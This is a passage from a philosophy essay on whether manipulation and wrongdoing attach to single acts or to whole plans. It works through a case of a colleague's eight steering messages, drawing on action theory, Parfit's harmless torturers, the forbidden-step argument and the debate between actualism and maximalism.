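His answer in *Aikens* is that the law punishes the plot, and the step may remain innocent, while his answer in *Swift* is that the step itself can become unlawful. The U.S. Supreme Court followed *Swift* in a 1916 case about posting letters to further a forbidden scheme. Posting a letter is about as ordinary as asking a colleague how he sleeps, but the Court held that intent can make an otherwise innocent act criminal if the act is a step in a plot.

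But Holmes also set a limit in *Swift*. He wrote that an act isn't always unlawful just because someone does it to bring about an unlawful result, since preparing to do something differs from attempting it. The line between them is "a question of proximity and degree". These cases concern trade and the post, so they don't prove anything about manipulation, but they suggest that someone can accept the inheritance argument for some steps of a plan without accepting it for all of them.

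### One act under several descriptions

Philosophers of action explain more exactly how an act's aim partly determines what the act is. In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man moves his arm up and down to pump water into a house, knowing that the water is poisoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that we can keep asking him why. He is moving his arm because he is operating a pump, operating the pump because he is pumping water, and pumping water because he is poisoning the people in the house. Anscombe thinks these answers all describe a single action. If the pumping also scares a squirrel, that is another true description of the action, but he doesn't scare the squirrel intentionally.

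In another of her examples, a man is sawing a plank that happens to be Smith's. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, quotes her remark that sawing Smith's plank isn't something he does in addition to sawing. The page adds that to hold someone responsible, we need to ask whether he knew, or should have known, that the damaging description fit what he was doing. Vera knows what her question is for, so she can't use ignorance as an excuse.

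We can ask Vera the same series of "why" questions. She is asking Tom how he sleeps because she is getting him to notice how tired he is, and she is doing that because she is getting him to withdraw. If "getting him to withdraw" describes what she is doing as she sends message one, she can't defend the message as a separate, innocent question.

Vera differs from the pumper, however, because she has seven more moves to make and Tom has to respond to them. The pumper's wider actions contain the narrower ones like Russian dolls, as Elijah Millgram puts it, with the same arm movement at the centre of them all. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that if we keep asking "Why?", the answers eventually reach too far into the future to describe what is happening now, and state only the intention with which the person is acting. On day one, "I'm getting him to withdraw" may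 state only Vera's intention in asking about Tom's sleep.

Treating the question and the whole influence as one act also creates a timing problem. Vera asked about Tom's sleep two weeks before he withdrew. If her asking was the same act as her getting him to withdraw, she apparently got him to withdraw two weeks before he did. Anscombe raises the same difficulty about the pumper when she asks at what moment he is poisoning anyone.

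Alvin Goldman and others avoid this result by counting acts with different properties as different acts. On this view, Vera does two things by sending message one. She asks a harmless question, and she begins to work on Tom. But this way of counting has odd results too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling would be doing three different pumpings. Anscombe compared this to treating the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* as different men.

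The inheritance argument is simpler if we count acts coarsely, because the question about sleep is then itself the act with the bad aim. But how we count acts doesn't decide whether Vera wronged Tom on day one. If she did, we can say either that her question was manipulative under one description or that she did something manipulative in asking it.

### Plans and their phases

The premise about plans needs an explanation of how one intention can guide a fortnight of messages. Donald Davidson mostly discussed quick, finished actions, such as flicking a switch. Michael Bratman argues that people also need intentions for the future, because they can't deliberate about everything all the time. Such an intention settles a question and helps coordinate what the person does next. Someone who has decided to spend a holiday in Daytona Beach no longer compares it with Poughkeepsie, but she still has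 to book a hotel. She fills the gaps in her plan as the holiday approaches.

Once planned Vera has settled on getting Tom out, she likewise only has to decide how and when. She fits message five to his daughter's exams and message seven to the deadline. Her intention to ask about his sleep is part of this larger plan. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* distinguishes intending to act, acting with an intention, and acting intentionally. On day one Vera does all three. She intends to send seven more messages, asks about Tom's sleep with the intention of getting him out, and asks intentionally.

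Michael Thompson (2008), in *Life and Action*, connects a whole action to its steps even more closely. He starts from ordinary explanations such as "I'm breaking these eggs because I'm making an omelette", which explain one action by a larger action that is already under way. Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, a set of lecture notes, gives the following version of Thompson's view:

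A is φ-ing intentionally if and only if there is some ψ such that A is ψ-ing because A is φ-ing.

Making the omelette is intentional because it explains breaking the eggs. If breaking the eggs is intentional too, it must explain some smaller action, such as tapping one on the edge of a bowl. That action must explain a smaller one, and so on. Thompson accepts that everyone who acts intentionally therefore performs infinitely many intentional actions, but he denies that people must think of them all beforehand.

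On this view, Vera asks about Tom's sleep because she is getting him to withdraw, and she types "How" because she is asking about his sleep. If the plan made every step in carrying it out manipulative, typing that word and pressing the H key would both be manipulative acts. It is more natural to call the keystroke part of a manipulative act, but then we could say the same of message one, without calling the message itself manipulative.

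A defender of the inheritance argument can reply that a message reaches Tom and may affect him, whereas a keystroke doesn't. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but it relies on what the message does to Tom, and not only on the plan behind it. Bratman and Thompson help to show that Vera sends message one in the course of manipulating Tom, but not that she manipulates him by sending it.

### The argument applied to the five versions

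A defender of the inheritance argument can easily explain the friendly version. The friend uses the same words as Vera but without Vera's aim, so her question is only about sleep. But this doesn't favour act-based accounts over plan-based ones, because the friend has no plan to get Tom out either.

Interrupted Vera stops after two messages because another firm has offered her a job. When she sent the first message, she had the same plan as planned Vera and had carried out the same amount of it. So if the question about sleep was manipulative in the planned version, it was manipulative here too, because the later job offer can't have changed her reason for asking it. Anyone reluctant to say that she manipulated Tom with one kind question and one true story should also doubt that planned Vera had manipulated him by that point.

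We can partly explain this reluctance by distinguishing what someone is doing from what she has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Donald, who is buttering toast when a scream makes him drop it in the toilet. He was buttering the toast, though he never finished. In the same way, Vera may have been manipulating Tom without having manipulated him.

The interrupted version also raises an objection to Thompson. Speaks imagines a man who doesn't yet know he has no jelly and says he is getting a knife because he is making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. He isn't making the sandwich, yet he has a reason for getting the knife. His reason seems to be that he *wants* to make one, and presumably it would have been the same if there had been jelly. Thompson replies that the argument proves too much. If all the knives turned out to be dirty, the man wouldn't be getting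 a knife either, and by the same reasoning people would have reasons only for trying to do things, never for doing them. Speaks asks whether this would be absurd.

In the case where Vera is interrupted, both sides can explain her first message by her intention. She aimed to make Tom withdraw, whether she was already getting him to withdraw or only wanted to.

Holmes's distinction between preparation and attempt is more useful here. Vera was preparing if she asked about Tom's sleep only to find out whether tiredness was worth mentioning, but she had begun the attempt if her aim was to make him dwell on how tired he was.

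In the midway version, Vera sends the first four messages out of ordinary interest and forms her aim only after that. Davidson's best-known example helps with this case. Someone flips a switch, which turns on the light, which alerts a burglar. Davidson counts all of this as one action, because we can extend the description of what someone did to include its effects. Joel Feinberg called this the "accordion effect". But the person doesn't alert the burglar intentionally, since they don't know he is there.

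Vera's first four messages can gain new descriptions in the same way. If she later uses what Tom told her about his sleep, her question becomes the one that gave her the means to influence him, but she still didn't ask it for that purpose. So the first four messages don't become manipulative, although they may have affected Tom as much as in the planned version. Vera's wrongdoing starts with message five and includes letting Tom go on trusting her as a colleague with no stake in his decision.

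Adaptive Vera has no script, but on Bratman's view she doesn't need one, because he counts policies as intentions too. Exercising once a week is one such policy, and "say whatever will move Tom towards withdrawing" is another. In one respect she fits the inheritance argument better than planned Vera does, because she chooses each message for the effect she expects it to have at that moment. But her policy allows honest means as well as dishonest ones, so if a fair account of the job would be enough to make Tom withdraw, she will give him one. Her willingness to mislead him if necessary doesn't show that she meant to mislead him with any message she actually sent.

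The argument was made for the case of planned Vera, and the invented numbers from the discussion of Noggle's definition give it some support. There, each of her first five messages added ten percentage points to the weight Tom gives health and family, and the third took him past the 50% she thinks right. If only the messages that leave him above 50% are manipulative, the first two are innocent and the next three are not. If Vera had asked about his sleep last instead of first, that question would have been manipulative instead of innocent, although it would have added the same ten points to the same planned total. It seems better to treat all five alike, either by calling each of them manipulative or by calling each a part of one manipulation.

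Suppose Vera also says "good morning" to Tom in the corridor on day five, as she does to everyone. She is in the middle of manipulating him, but the greeting isn't part of the manipulation because it isn't a step in her plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kevin Falvey's point that a person can be doing something in a broad sense while doing nothing, in a narrower sense, for its sake. For example, someone who stops to cook a snack may still be writing a letter, even though the cooking isn't part of the writing.

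The case would be different if Vera usually ignored Tom and greeted him only to keep him well disposed. She might also have both motives. Davidson discusses a similar case, in which Larry goes to a barber for a haircut but might also have wanted the cream soda sold there. According to Davidson, the reason that explains the visit is the one that caused it. So we need to know which motive made Vera say "good morning", not just which motives she had.

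Even a step that Vera takes only for the plan may not be manipulative. She charges her phone so that she can message Tom, but charging a phone doesn't influence him. Message seven, about the deadline, does influence him, but it may only give him information he needs. The inheritance argument therefore needs a further condition, that Vera intends the step itself to help distort Tom's judgement or hide her aim. The story about the burned-out manager meets this condition, and so does the question about sleep if she asks it to make him dwell on tiredness. The habitual "good morning" doesn't meet it, and the reminder about the deadline may not.

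### Five candidates for what is manipulative

If the plan makes some of the messages manipulative but not others, we still have to say what is manipulative in the first place. It could be the act in its context, the extended action, the plan, the strategy or Vera's character. The table shows what each answer implies.

| What is manipulative | Planned | Interrupted | Midway | Adaptive | Friendly |
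|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act in context | The messages Vera means to distort or conceal | One or both messages, on the same test | Some or all of messages five to eight | The messages she means to distort or conceal | None |
| Extended action | One action lasting two weeks | One action, begun but not finished | One action, starting at message five | One action lasting two weeks | None |
| Plan | The whole plan | The whole plan, mostly not carried out | The plan formed after message four | Her policy, if that counts as a plan | None |
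| Strategy | Depends on what she would do if Tom surprised her | As in the planned version | Depends on her replies from then on | Depends on what her rule would have produced | None, if she would accept either decision |
| Character | No verdict from one conversation | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

Judging acts in context lets Tom object to particular messages. But if six of the eight are manipulative acts, it sounds as though Vera manipulated him six times, when Tom would more naturally say that she did it once. Anscombe and Davidson can't reduce the six to one, because they treat several descriptions of one movement as descriptions of a single action, and Vera made a new movement for each message.

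Counting the whole fortnight as one extended action gives the same count as Tom would, and people usually count long activities, such as writing a book, this way. But it is hard to say where the action begins. Thompson and others think that the divisions between intending to make an omelette, buying the milk and breaking the eggs are largely arbitrary. If that is right, Vera may already have been manipulating Tom when she drafted the messages at home. Gideon Yaffe and Sarah Paul criticise merging the phases like this, and Vera's case gives some reason to agree with them, since nothing she did at home had reached Tom.

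That is an even bigger problem if manipulation belongs to the plan itself. Suppose Vera writes all eight messages and then deletes them. She had a manipulative plan but manipulated nobody. A plan-based account can allow for this by requiring her to carry out at least part of the plan, but it then needs a standard for how much is enough, which is the problem Holmes left to proximity and degree.

Character explains what Vera is like better than it explains what she did to Tom. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. By his own standards he never leads anyone astray, so on Noggle's definition he never manipulates anyone. Yet a reviewer of Werner's paper pointed out that psychologists routinely describe traits like Egon's as manipulative. Werner uses the case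 to criticise Noggle's definition, though he admits that such an extreme case may tell us little about everyday manipulation. In any case, a manipulative person can ask about a colleague's sleep out of real concern, and someone can manipulate another person once despite usually being straightforward.

### The replies Vera never sent

A strategy includes more than any of these because it also covers what Vera would have said if Tom had resisted. A complete strategy has to cover 255 situations, and the transcript shows only eight of them. Suppose Tom had answered message three by saying that longer hours didn't worry him. One possible Vera would have wished him luck, while another would have invented a rumour that the last manager's marriage broke up over the job. If Tom never gives that answer, both Veras send the same eight messages.

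Treating these two people differently may seem unfair, because the second Vera never told the lie and may never have thought of it. Most people would probably say something manipulative in at least one of 255 situations, especially if they were desperate, so if one bad branch made a whole strategy manipulative, very few conversations would be innocent. Another difficulty is that Planned Vera has a script and no fallback, so there may be no fact about what she would have said if Tom had talked about his pension.

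The best reply is that unspoken branches are evidence of Vera's aim, and we blame her only for what she did with that aim. Philosophers of action already use facts about what someone would have done to work out why they acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mary, who eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then on some accounts she ate it for her health. We can use these facts to understand why she ate the asparagus without praising or blaming her for a meal she never ate.

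Feedback can show an aim too. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and this thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His wish caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Some philosophers explain this by noting that he wasn't adjusting what he did to his goal. If the rope had been stickier, his hands wouldn't have moved differently. Adaptive Vera does adjust. If she would have turned to his daughter had sleep failed to worry Tom, that suggests she was trying to get him out all along, but if she would have dropped the subject, it suggests she wasn't.

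This evidence has limits. Planned Vera clearly has the aim even though she doesn't adjust her script, so a lack of feedback doesn't prove innocence. A willingness to lie if Tom asked about her interest in the post shows something about her honesty, but she might lie out of embarrassment rather than to get him out. Because nobody can repeat the fortnight with a colder Tom, an observer would have to rely on other evidence, such as drafts of the messages, remarks to a friend, or how she treated another candidate.

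Motives are hard to establish even without unspoken branches. Noggle says that to know whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be and already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Tom would need to know the same things about the worry Vera caused. Noggle concludes that we should encourage people to examine their own intentions, and rely less on blame and punishment. The newspaper managers in *Aikens* similarly objected that if a right depends on motives, it depends on the whim of a jury. Holmes answered that we must assume a court finds facts only when someone has proved them. That is reasonable for a court with witnesses and documents, but it helps Tom less because he has only eight texts.

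An unspoken branch of a plan can also affect the target's decision, if the target expects it. In the game that explained what a strategy is, player 1 chose U because of what player 2 would have done after D. Suppose Tom knows that Vera stops speaking to colleagues who refuse her. Her expected silence then puts pressure on him even if she never has to carry it out, just as a parent can give in to a tenth request because she expects an eleventh. In the original story Tom has no such expectation, so Vera's unsent replies may be evidence of her aim but don't affect his decision.

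### Whether plans require a new theory

Much of the disagreement between act-based and plan-based accounts is about how to count acts. Two philosophers can agree about what Vera wrote, what she intended and what happened to Tom, yet disagree about whether she performed several acts with one manipulative intention or a single act in several phases. Holmes himself quoted an English judgment that "the very plot is an act in itself". Anyone who accepts that an act can last two weeks can apply an act-based definition to Vera without changing the definition.

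The choice is more than verbal, because the two ways of counting can lead people to look for different evidence. To find out whether the story about the burned-out manager was manipulative, we have to know what else Vera meant to tell Tom and what she meant to leave out. Someone who considers only each message's immediate purpose will miss this, however carefully they apply the definition. An act-based account therefore has to allow the intention behind a message to include the whole plan. This merely clarifies accounts that already define manipulation by an attempt or an aim, but it would substantively change an account based only on the technique used in each message.

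A plan-based account also makes a difference if it counts people as manipulators for plans they have barely begun, or treats every step as manipulative just because the plan required it. Both verdicts seem wrong. Vera manipulates nobody by deleting her drafts, and she doesn't manipulate Tom by charging her phone.

The inheritance argument is strong enough to make the planned Vera case a poor example of the non-compositional claim. She meant at least some of her messages to distort Tom's judgement, so we can find fault with those messages once we know her plan. To show that a whole can be manipulative when none of its parts is, even in context, we would need a series of acts that nobody planned.

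## Whether a whole can be wrong when none of its parts is

Suppose Tom complains, and Vera answers that she was allowed to send each of the eight messages. If she was, it is hard to see how sending them all could be wrong. Her defence is about whether she acted wrongly, which is a separate question from whether she was manipulative. Moral philosophers have studied this kind of defence with examples ranging from pollution to a professor who procrastinates, and their arguments help show how far it succeeds.

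### Adding and interacting

Vera's defence assumes that wrongness adds up, so eight parts with no wrongness must make a whole with none. *The Significance of Value Additivity* calls value "additive" if the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. The philosopher G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming that value is additive, and there are many everyday exceptions. A football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant players who don't, and tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish.

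Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) criticises a similar assumption in moral arguments. To find out whether a feature matters morally, philosophers often compare two cases that differ only in that feature. If the difference changes the verdict, they conclude that the feature matters in general, and if it doesn't, that it never matters. Both conclusions assume that the feature contributes the same amount wherever it occurs, which Kagan calls the additive fallacy.

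If a colleague who secretly wants the vacant post asks Tom only how he is sleeping, her hidden interest may make no moral difference to that question. It could still make a moral difference to "Will you withdraw?", because Tom has much more reason to want to know about her interest when she asks him that.

Messages can interact too. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that neither the question about sleep nor the story about the burned-out manager would affect Tom by itself, but that together they add ten percentage points to the weight he gives his health. Whichever message Vera sends second then adds all ten points, so neither has a fixed share of the effect.

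### The harmless torturers

Eight messages could also do harm in a simpler way, if each has an effect too small to notice. Derek Parfit's unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) returns to an example from his book *Reasons and Persons*. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer caused one victim severe pain by turning a switch many times, although no single turn made a noticeable difference. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of many victims' machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

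In *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, Kai Spiekermann (2014) simplifies the case to one victim who receives 1,000 volts from a large group. With 10,000 torturers, each adds a tenth of a volt. The full shock is excruciating, yet the victim can't tell whether any given torturer has pressed the button.

In his book, Parfit suggested that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He withdrew the suggestion in the 1988 draft. He had come to think that the effects of each torturer's own act explain why it is wrong. Pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, and a tiny increase for each of many victims adds up to a serious amount of suffering.

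Parfit supports this with a story about a torturer's nephew, who visits on the torturers' day off and gets the chance to press the button once. The machines are already half primed, as they would be if half the torturers had pressed their buttons. His uncle says that lightning caused this. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether the uncle is telling the truth, because the nephew's act has the same effect on the victims either way. On Parfit's view, the act is wrong because of the pain it adds, whether or not the nephew belongs to a group of torturers.

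Not everyone accepts that pain can get worse unnoticed. Spiekermann sets out four claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

- Whether an act is wrong depends only on the consequences of that act, holding everyone else's acts fixed.
- An act is wrong only if it can be expected to cause harm that somebody experiences.
- In some cases, no single contribution changes what anybody experiences, although all the contributions together do.
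- Contributing in such a case is wrong.

Parfit gives up the first claim in his book and the second in his later draft. Kagan rejects the third in a 2011 article, arguing that small contributions must cross a threshold somewhere, so each one carries some chance of causing a harm that the victim feels. If the victim notices only every hundredth press, for example, a torturer who doesn't know how many others have pressed has a one in a hundred chance of making the pain noticeably worse. Julia Nefsky replied that year that Kagan hadn't ruled out cases in which no single press is noticeable.

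Every torturer acts wrongly under each of these solutions, so none of them gives Vera's critics an example of a wrong whole made of innocent parts. On Parfit's later view, each torturer does a little harm and the harms add up, which corresponds to the accumulation claim. On his earlier view, each act is wrong because of the set it belongs to, which corresponds to the context claim.

The torturers' contributions also don't interact. Parfit explains the difference between additive and interacting effects with a water cart that will be driven to wounded men in a desert. While the cart has room, each helper who pours in a pint gives the men the same small amount of extra water, however many others have poured, so the effects are purely additive. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes a pint overflow, so the effect of one act depends on how many other people have acted.

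Some of Vera's messages are unlike the volts and the pints. Her suggestion of a list of pros and cons helps her only if the earlier messages have already worked, so it isn't just another small dose of pressure. Someone who measured each message's effect separately and added up the results could therefore get the total badly wrong, even if every measurement was accurate.

### Right separately and wrong together

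Several people may act wrongly together even when none of them acts wrongly individually. Parfit discusses an example by Donald Regan in which two people each choose A or B and can't easily communicate. The result is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose A, neither could have improved the result alone, because switching to B would have produced the bad one. Parfit therefore thinks that each acts rightly, given what the other does, but that the two together act wrongly, since they could both have chosen B. He compares this to the way people who are weak individually can be strong as a group.

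Parfit says something similar about two men who happen to shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither man shortens the victim's life, because the other would have killed him anyway. In what Parfit calls the objective sense, which ignores what people have reason to believe, they together act wrongly but neither does so individually. In the ordinary sense each of them acts wrongly, since each is trying to commit murder.

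Björn Petersson suggests in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that each shot may be wrong because it is causally connected to the death, even if it makes no difference to whether the victim dies. If so, the shooters are no longer an example of a collective wrong without individual wrongs.

Parfit's claim that a group can act wrongly is weaker than it sounds. He thinks only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, so he blames nobody when he says a group acted wrongly. He also says his theory can do without the claim if it makes no sense to treat a group as a moral agent.

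Unlike Regan's pair, Vera is one person acting over two weeks. Parfit says that when someone decides what to do, other people's acts are "part of the circumstances". By the time Vera writes message eight, the same is true of her own first seven messages. She can't unsend them, but she knows about them and can take them into account.

### The forbidden step

This gives opponents of purely collective wrongs their main argument. Suppose two medicines are safe separately but dangerous together.

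1. A patient must not take both A and B.
2. It doesn't follow that she must not take A, or that she must not take B, because she can safely take either one alone.
3. In the morning she takes A, and she can't undo this.
4. The only way she can still avoid taking both is not to take B.
5. If someone must avoid something and has only one way left to avoid it, she must avoid it in that way.
6. So she must not take B.

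Let O mean "it ought to be the case that", ¬ mean "not" and ∧ mean "and". O¬(A∧B) means only that the patient ought to leave out at least one of the medicines. It implies neither O¬A nor O¬B. But once A is settled, ¬(A∧B) is true only if ¬B is true, so the obligation to leave out at least one medicine becomes an obligation to leave out B.

The same reasoning applies to longer series. If someone must not take all eight steps in a series and has already taken seven, she must not take the eighth. One of the earlier steps may have been wrong too. Even where a law prohibits a course of conduct but no particular act in it, a person who knows the law must not complete the course. So it seems that nobody can carry out a forbidden series without doing something wrong at some point.

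The argument applies only when one person takes the steps one after another and can still avoid the last one. If the patient swallows both pills at once, she takes neither before the other, so we can't use the argument to identify either as the pill she shouldn't have taken. It doesn't apply to Regan's pair either, because neither knows what the other has chosen. The argument also assumes that there is a last permissible step, and in some cases nobody can name one.

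Within those limits, the argument works against the idea that one person's series of acts can be wrong even if none of the acts in it is. But it doesn't show that wrongness belongs primarily to single acts. Taking B is wrong only because taking both is wrong, and someone who knew nothing about A would have no reason to object to B. So Vera's critics can point to a message she shouldn't have sent, but they still have to describe the rest of the series to explain why.

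### Wrong to send, but not manipulative

Suppose it is wrong for Vera to lead Tom through all eight messages without telling him that she may want the post. The forbidden-step argument then implies that, after seven messages, she should not send the eighth. But in the eighth she openly asks whether he will withdraw, and it hides less about what she wants than any of the others.

Suppose a witness has sworn not to contradict herself and has said that Ann is taller than Ben and that Ben is taller than Carl. She must not now say that Carl is taller than Ann, but the contradiction would belong to all three sentences together, not to that one by itself.

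The same could be true of manipulation. If we score each of Vera's messages in context for whether it is wrong to send, at least one must get a 1, perhaps giving 00000001. But that message need not get a 1 when we score the messages for whether they are manipulative. So the forbidden-step argument counts against the non-compositional claim about wrongness, at least for one person acting in stages, but leaves the non-compositional claim about manipulation open.

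Some philosophers would still call message eight manipulative, and Gorin's Transparency Norm counts against it. But that objection is to the concealment, so it would apply wherever the message came in the series. The forbidden-step argument rules out message eight only because of its position. If Vera had asked the same questions in a different order and ended by asking how Tom was sleeping, the argument would have ruled out that question instead.

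Vera also has options on the last day besides asking or keeping quiet. She could write, "Before you answer, you should know that I may apply too." If the wrong lies in steering Tom while hiding her interest, this sentence lets her ask without completing the wrong. She must not ask without telling him. If Tom decides to withdraw after message seven, before she asks, the step she must avoid may be an omission, such as saying nothing while he hands in his withdrawal.

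The argument applies equally to planned and midway Vera, because both have sent seven messages by the last day. It doesn't matter that midway Vera sent the first four out of ordinary interest. Interrupted Vera never gets far enough for the argument to apply, although she may have acted wrongly for another reason, such as the intention behind her first message.

Patricia Greenspan, in a paper for the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, thinks there may also be manipulation that wrongs nobody. People drop hints, steer a conversation towards their favourite topic, or present their own wishes as shared. If the other person can easily recognise and resist this, as we expect of a socially skilled adult, Greenspan sees no moral complaint, although that person might still prefer them to be more straightforward. If Tom could easily have seen where Vera's questions were going, Vera could admit to some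 manipulation and deny that she wronged him.

### Judging the step or the whole first

Most people can accept that Vera shouldn't send the last message, but it is harder to say whether she should send the first. Suppose that she could ask how Tom is sleeping and then leave his decision alone, but that if she asks, she will in fact go on to steer him out of the race.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) discusses a professor with the same problem. Holly Smith devised the example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a variation in 1986. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write it, the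 student will get no offer. The professor is able to write the review, but if she agrees to, she won't write it.

Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could take. Actualists think she ought to decline, because what would actually happen if she declined is better than what would happen if she agreed. An actualist would tell Vera not to ask Tom about his sleep, whereas a possibilist would let her ask if the question is part of the best course of action she could take over the fortnight.

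The main objection to possibilism is that people who follow it can bring about the worst result. If much more than a job depended on the professor, it would seem reckless to tell her to agree when we know she won't write the review. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write it.

Actualism seems to excuse people too easily. The professor escapes a duty just because she is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more extreme example of a murderer who could avoid killing anyone on either of two occasions. If he kills nobody on the first, he will kill ten people on the second, but if he kills one person on the first, he will kill nobody on the second. According to actualism, he should kill the one person, even though he could avoid killing anyone.

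Jackson and Pargetter hold that the professor ought to agree and write the review, but also that she ought not to agree. They see no conflict, because the first judgement compares whole courses of action while the second compares only what she can do now. They must therefore deny the natural principle that anyone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen instead distinguish two senses of "ought". In their practical sense, a person with known failings sometimes ought to do something wrong now so that she doesn't do something worse later.

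In *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility* (2016), Douglas Portmore asks more generally whether we should judge small acts or large ones first. In one of his examples, the best thing someone can do is open a bag of cookies and eat just one, but if he opens the bag, he will eat them all and get sick. If we test every act by its consequences, opening the bag and eating one passes, while opening the bag fails. The test then permits an act but forbids a necessary part of it.

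Portmore blames this result on *omnism*, the view that we should apply the same test to every option, large or small. He defends *maximalism*, the view that we should apply it directly only to maximal options. An option is maximal if no other option includes it, or if the only options that include it are equivalent to it in everything that matters. A smaller option is permissible if and only if some permissible larger option includes it. So opening the bag is permissible, because opening it and eating one is. Campbell Brown's *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2017) also defends maximalism, and points out that the problem can arise for Kantians, who ask whether everyone could act on the same principle, as well as for people who judge acts by their consequences.

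Maximalism has its own version of the worst-outcome problem. Portmore describes a doctor whose patient needs an injection. She could give the proper dose, but she is forming the intention to kill him out of racial hatred and will give a fatal dose if she injects him at all. By the maximalist rule she may inject him, because giving the proper dose includes injecting him. A maximalist can reply that this doesn't permit her to inject him in any way she likes, just as permission to bake a pumpkin pie implies permission to bake a pie but not every kind of pie. The reply is fair, but it doesn't give someone deciding whether to hand her the syringe any reason to expect that she won't kill him.

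In Vera's case, maximalism gives almost the opposite result to the inheritance argument. On the inheritance argument, a manipulative plan makes its steps manipulative. On maximalism, a wrong whole doesn't make its parts wrong, but a permissible whole makes all its parts permissible. Vera may ask Tom on the first day how he is sleeping, because she could act permissibly over the fortnight in many ways that include this question, such as by later telling him that she might apply. By the last day, no permissible course still open to her includes asking him to withdraw without telling him this, so she may not do so.

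This verdict on the first day depends on how we describe what Vera does. If the description includes her purpose, maximalism can condemn her first message after all, because there may be no permissible fortnight in which she asks about Tom's sleep in order to distort his judgement. A maximalist therefore still has to decide how much of Vera's plan to include in the description.

The forbidden-step argument doesn't require us to settle this debate. Once the professor has agreed to review the paper, both sides can tell her to write the review, and both can usually tell Vera not to complete the series. An actualist might make an exception if Vera would otherwise do something worse, such as inventing a rumour about the last manager, because a misleading request would then be the lesser evil.

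### Eight colleagues without a plan

Suppose that in the scattered version, the eight colleagues' uncoordinated messages together give Tom a one-sided picture of the job, and he withdraws from a post he would have enjoyed.

The forbidden-step argument can't show that the eighth colleague did anything wrong in the ordinary sense. The earlier messages have already been sent by the time she writes, but she doesn't know about them, so she has no reason to take account of them. It would be different if she saw all seven on Tom's phone and noticed how worried he looked. She could then leave the question until later, or say something in favour of the job first.

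In the scattered version, the eight messages come from different people, so it is harder to treat them as one action than it is with Vera's. Spiekermann makes a similar point about pollution. One short drive may have no noticeable effect, but if one person makes many such drives, we can count them together as a larger action that does. It is harder to find fault when many people each drive once.

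Spiekermann's tentative answer to such problems is that an act can be wrong because it could cause harm together with acts that other people might perform. This works well for the torturers, who know what their buttons are for, but it seems too demanding for Tom's colleagues. Almost any friendly remark could mislead someone if enough other people made similar ones, so people would have to consider what everyone else had said before asking a friend about his sleep.

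A more modest claim is that the colleagues together perhaps acted wrongly in Parfit's objective sense, because if they had known everything, they should have sent Tom a more balanced set of messages. This claim does not imply that anyone is to blame. Parfit notes that utilitarians say, in the same sense, that Hitler's parents acted wrongly by having a child, although the parents could not have known what would follow.

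Greenspan gives more support to the idea that a group can manipulate. She argues that manipulation shows the importance of "evaluating acts and properties of groups as well as individuals". One of her examples is a faculty meeting where everyone is expected to announce their vote before the secret ballot, so that the group reaches consensus. Perhaps no one directs this, and nothing about it is hidden, but the custom makes dissent harder for most people, and she thinks it compromises their autonomy to that extent.

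Tom's colleagues have no such custom. Greenspan thinks that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it sets unfair terms for dealing with other people. A manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over somebody else's choice. Each colleague takes a small, ordinary share, and no office rule makes them all influence Tom in the same direction. Greenspan's example of a faculty meeting shows that a practice can be manipulative without a manipulator in charge, but the colleagues' influence aligns by coincidence rather than through a practice.

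A small change to the story brings the two closer. Greenspan also counts some unconscious influence as manipulation, as when someone selectively approves of women in supportive roles without noticing the pattern. Suppose Tom's colleagues all warm to him when he talks about his daughter and change the subject when he talks about promotion, because they share an unexamined idea of what suits him. They still haven't coordinated, and none of them wants him to withdraw. But their messages now point in one direction for a common reason, and Tom could object to how the office treats him even if he couldn't object much to how any one colleague does.

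Microaggressions, small slights that people often direct at members of marginalised groups without meaning to, raise the same problem about harm and blame. A single slight may do no noticeable damage, but years of them do a great deal. Christina Friedlaender argued in 2018 that the usual response, blaming each person for their own contribution, is inadequate when people act unconsciously. Friedlaender draws on Iris Marion Young's work on structural injustice to argue that contributors are still responsible for responding to the cumulative harm.

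This seems reasonable to say to Tom's colleagues too. If they compare notes before the deadline and realize what happened, they should tell him that the messages were a coincidence and remind him of what is good about the job. They would owe him this because they helped mislead him, even though none of them meant to. But a duty to help put the harm right doesn't make them manipulators.

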